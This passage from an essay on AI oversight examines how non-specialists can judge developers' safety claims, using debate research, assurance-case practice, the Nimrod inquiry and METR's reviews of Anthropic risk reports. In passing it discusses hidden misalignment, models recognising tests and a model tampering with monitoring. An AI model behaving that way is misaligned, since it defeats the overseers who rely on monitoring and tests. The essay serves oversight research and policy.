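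The overseer needs evidence that the advisers can't invent. Irving and colleagues note that there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. An outside evaluator with access to the test records could confirm each quotation, as the program did in Khan and colleagues' experiment. A rule could also discourage unsupported claims. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), judges of mathematical debates must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it.

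Unlike most of these judges, overseers can reject a claim, ask for more tests or delay a decision. Opposing experts in court often make jurors doubt both sides, and overseers who hear every safety claim attacked might also start to reject sound ones. Experiments that make judges pick one of two opposing answers can't detect this effect, because judges who doubt both sides equally can only guess. To detect it, researchers would have to give judges both sound and unsound claims and let them reject any claim outright.

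## Evidence from reviewers of real safety documents

Researchers who study debate choose questions whose answers they already know. People who review real safety documents rarely find out whether they were right, but they face problems that experiments leave out, such as a supplier that hasn't finished its analysis or a developer that withholds some of its evidence.

### How practitioners judge safety cases

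For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases, mostly about safety, for real systems. They averaged 16 years of experience in assurance, in industries such as cars, defence, aviation, rail and nuclear power. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them, but only five had been responsible for approving them. Their answers therefore apply more to specialists than to lay overseers.

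Seventeen had used structured notations such as GSN, 13 had used narrative, meaning ordinary written reports, and 11 of them had used both. In a 2012 survey of 52 practitioners that Diemert and colleagues summarise, most preferred text and few used diagrams. Notation has probably become more common since then, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

People who liked structured notation mainly said it helped them organise information. One had hundreds of pages of hard-to-navigate safety documents and used the assurance case to connect each piece of evidence to the argument. Four people had complaints, including one who said that notations add unnecessary elements, such as context, when an argument consists only of premises and reasoning.

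Both opinions could be right. The symbols help an author organise hundreds of documents, but a board member who reads one safety case a year has to learn the same symbols for much less benefit.

All 19 relied on review by colleagues or outsiders, though one thought that people trusted it too much. Only five described reviewers who checked every step to see whether the premises supported the conclusion. They contrasted this with reviews for spelling or notation errors. An overseer who hears that experts have reviewed a safety case should therefore ask what the experts checked.

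Diemert and colleagues describe a method by Holloway and Wasson for checking a single step. The reviewer asks whether the step is properly written, whether its premises are acceptable, whether its reasoning is acceptable, and whether accepting the conclusion is justified. In the monitoring claim, the premise about 300 clean tests may be acceptable even if the reasoning from tests to real use is not. These questions don't require any notation, but checking a whole case this way takes time. One industrial case had about 500 elements, which would take more than eight hours at a minute each.

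Thirteen of the 19 participants disliked methods that calculate a number for confidence, and only two had used one on a real system. Some shared Graydon and Holloway's worry that people would trust an unreliable number too much.

Fourteen had used their assessments to communicate with managers or other interested parties, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy a system. Diemert and colleagues did not ask the recipients what they had understood.

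Seventeen said that assessing confidence had helped their past projects. But serious accidents are rare, and if a system never fails, a bad safety case for it looks the same as a good one, so practitioners can sincerely believe that untested methods work. The researchers also recruited people through their professional networks and excluded anyone who had not worked on an assurance case, so they are unlikely to have heard from engineers who reject the whole approach.

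### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The fuel and the duct had been dangerously close for decades. The engineers who prepared the safety case had examined that part of the aircraft but underestimated the risk. According to Haddon-Cave, a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

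BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but told the Ministry that its work was complete and that the Nimrod was acceptably safe. QinetiQ supported the safety case without properly checking BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

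A better layout could have helped with one of these failures. If the first page had given the number of open hazards, the Ministry's team would have had an obvious reason to delay its approval. But BAE would have had to supply the number, and no layout would have corrected the engineers' mistaken view of the duct.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" and make them short, accessible and easy to understand. He also wanted the people who operate an aircraft to help write them instead of leaving it to outside contractors. The proposals are sensible, but an inquiry can't test whether a shorter document would have led anyone to notice the danger.

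One disaster also cannot show how often safety cases fail. Haddon-Cave examined this safety case because the aircraft had crashed, and he knew roughly where the fire had started. The original reviewers had to consider more than a hundred hazards without knowing which would matter.

### Confirmation bias and possible remedies

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, both in those who write the argument and in those who review it. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because safety engineering is valuable for finding ways a system can fail.

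The Ministry's team and its adviser accepted a bad safety case for the Nimrod, and a lay reader would be even less likely to recognise one. Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that this one was done badly, that every approach to safety depends on competent people, and that a regulator with a fixed list of rules can also overlook a new hazard. But this doesn't much help an overseer who has to tell whether a safety case is bad. Hobbs's experiment also offers some evidence that GSN encourages confirmation bias.

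One remedy is to have someone with no stake in the system's approval challenge the safety case. Separate employment isn't enough, because the Nimrod's safety case was flawed despite an independent adviser. The reviewer also needs the skill and time to check the work, and must be willing to tell a customer that the work isn't ready.

Another remedy is to write doubts, which engineers call defeaters, into the argument. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used them. One described a company whose engineers found about 25 new problems this way, around 12 of them hard to fix. This account closely resembles the one from BlackBerry QNX, and because the interviews are anonymous, readers can't tell whether it is a separate example.

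Diemert and colleagues also report difficulties with defeaters. Engineers have no rule for when to stop looking for them, and can often reword a defeater as an ordinary claim. They also disagree about whether to leave a defeater in the document after answering it. Some practitioners fear that readers who don't know the method will see the list and criticise the system unfairly. But deleting answered defeaters would stop overseers from checking the answers.

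Researchers also disagree about whether answering a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. Suppose someone asks whether the model could reach the monitor in all 300 tests, and the records show that it could. A reader who had always assumed this returns to their original level of confidence, while one who had already wondered about it now has better evidence than before.

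Goodenough and colleagues proposed measuring confidence by the number of doubts resolved out of the number raised. A developer that raised ten doubts about the monitoring claim and resolved nine would score 9 out of 10. The score would be the same whether the remaining doubt concerned a minor gap in the records or the model's ability to recognise every test. A developer could also improve its score by adding doubts that are easy to resolve.

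A counter-case is a separate document arguing that the system is unsafe. The developer could have a different team write it and judge that team by the problems it finds, which would reverse the usual incentive. For the monitoring claim, the team might look for signs that the model recognised the tests, or design new tests that are harder to recognise. The overseer would then read both documents.

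As with debate, overseers who always hear the opposing side might become more sceptical of both sound and unsound claims. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments on methods of assessing confidence, and counter-cases need them too.

### METR's review of a risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its review of 20 October 2026 is a rare public example of specialists checking a developer's argument about misalignment after reading some evidence that isn't public.

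The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, some divided into smaller ones. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they are probably not good at doing harmful things unnoticed. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades their behaviour and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Claim 6 is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

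Numbering the claims helps readers see what the conclusion depends on. Since Claim 6 offers only modest protection, the report needs strong support for Claim 1 or Claim 3.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

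An overseer who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that the reviewers accepted the conclusion without accepting the whole argument for it. The overseer also would not know that the reviewers' reason for accepting it will weaken as models become more capable, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

Anthropic's internal report contains some examples that the public version leaves out, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who fully understood the public report could therefore still have been too confident in the monitoring.

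METR's reviewers had limited access. They used only the internal report, not the records behind it, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. But when a developer can veto reviews, the public can't be sure that the published ones are typical.

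Anthropic has since changed the terms for some reviewers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can still require narrow redactions.

### What other reviews reveal about access

Reviewers can obtain evidence that nobody thought to include in a document. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR followed up on the arguments, which a reader of the finished report could not have done, and received further evidence that wasn't public. Both organisations then revised their documents.

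Access doesn't always worsen reviewers' opinion of the developer. In a March 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted report, saw other non-public evidence, and judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed a different assessment and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version, and published both its original and updated reviews and explained the differences.

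METR had much greater access for its next review of that subject. It analysed internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The October and November reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgement.

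Scripps News reports that even with more access, METR's staff had some disagreements about how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and that redactions limited the detail they could publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and had made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster.

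Overseers therefore have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. This creates a smaller conflict of interest than a consultant's fee would, although METR still needs the companies' cooperation to do its job.

### Problems that need different remedies

The Nimrod inquiry and METR's reviews suggest that clearer presentation would fix some problems with safety documents but not others.

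| Problem | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A limitation is far from the argument it affects | Anthropic's argument from its alignment assessment starts on page 45, and its section on underestimating evaluation awareness is on page 68 | Repeat the limitation next to the argument |
| The main conclusion hides unfinished work | BAE Systems called the Nimrod acceptably safe with many hazards still open | State the number of open hazards on the first page |
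| The developer withholds relevant evidence | Some examples about Anthropic's monitoring are missing from the public report | Let an outsider see it and report how it changes their opinion |
| The analysis contains a technical mistake | The engineers underestimated the danger from the Nimrod's hot duct | Have a specialist check the system or its records |
| Nobody has good enough evidence | A model may recognise every available test | Develop better tests, or limit how people use the model |

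A standard form could also help with withheld evidence. If the form has a field for it, the developer has to fill it in or leave a visible gap. The audit behind Evaluation Cards shows that such a form can expose many gaps in public test results. But a form can't establish whether the developer's answer is true, or whether the missing evidence would matter.

A reviewer could often say, without revealing the withheld evidence, whether it made the claim look stronger or weaker. METR did this for Anthropic's monitoring. A lay overseer can use that statement more easily than a list of blacked-out pages, if they have good reason to trust the reviewer.

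The last row of the table is the most difficult. If Anthropic's methods can't detect a higher risk, someone who reads every internal file may find no sign of it. Access would help an overseer learn that the evidence is weak, but somebody would still have to produce better evidence.

### Whether public bodies can check the claims

Public bodies need technical staff to use access or to judge whether an outside reviewer is any good. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the US Congress has too few. State legislators introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, and one draft of a federal law ran to nearly 270 pages. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff come to him whose only direction is that their boss wants to do something about AI.

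Without independent advice, legislators rely on briefings paid for by companies. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, says legislators need someone to help them understand "what they're not being told". A clearer briefing from the same company wouldn't meet that need.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice and closed it in the 1990s, after about 750 reports. Committees asked for the reports, and a board of legislators with equal party representation approved them. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits public spending for Congress, set up a technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment.

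Fellowship programmes also place technologists in congressional offices, though some critics say they have too many links to the industry. A new version of the old Office could cost about $100 million a year, according to one estimate in Transformer.

The article relies mainly on people who work on reforming Congress, and Hammond's organisation runs one of the training programmes. These sources are well placed to see the problem, but nobody tested how much expert staff would help legislators tell good safety claims from bad ones. Counting advisers is a poor substitute for such a test, because the judges in the court experiments had plenty of professional experience and still missed basic flaws.

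Regulators may face a similar shortage. A report cited by Lawfare found that the EU AI Office's planned staffing is inadequate. If the report is right, the office can make little use of its power to run evaluations.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 as relying on companies to manage risks and publish their evidence while public bodies check the claims. They say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents.

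Officials can easily check whether a company has published the required documents, described its redactions and reported an incident on time. They can also compare documents. If a company says its model is unlikely to tamper with monitoring and later reports that the model did so, officials have good reason to re-examine the original claim. Deciding whether 300 tests justified that claim is much harder, because officials have no routine legal right to test the model or read the company's test records.

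Contact between officials and researchers may help more than another simplified document. Oduro, Meyer and colleagues (2025) studied two efforts to connect research with policy, including the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, and concluded that such efforts depend on building relationships as well as simplifying findings. An official who knows an independent specialist can ask why a test result matters, follow up if the answer isn't clear, and ask about something the document left out. Two case studies aren't enough to show that such contact leads to better decisions.

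People with the right knowledge are also in demand elsewhere. One writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers now works at OpenAI.
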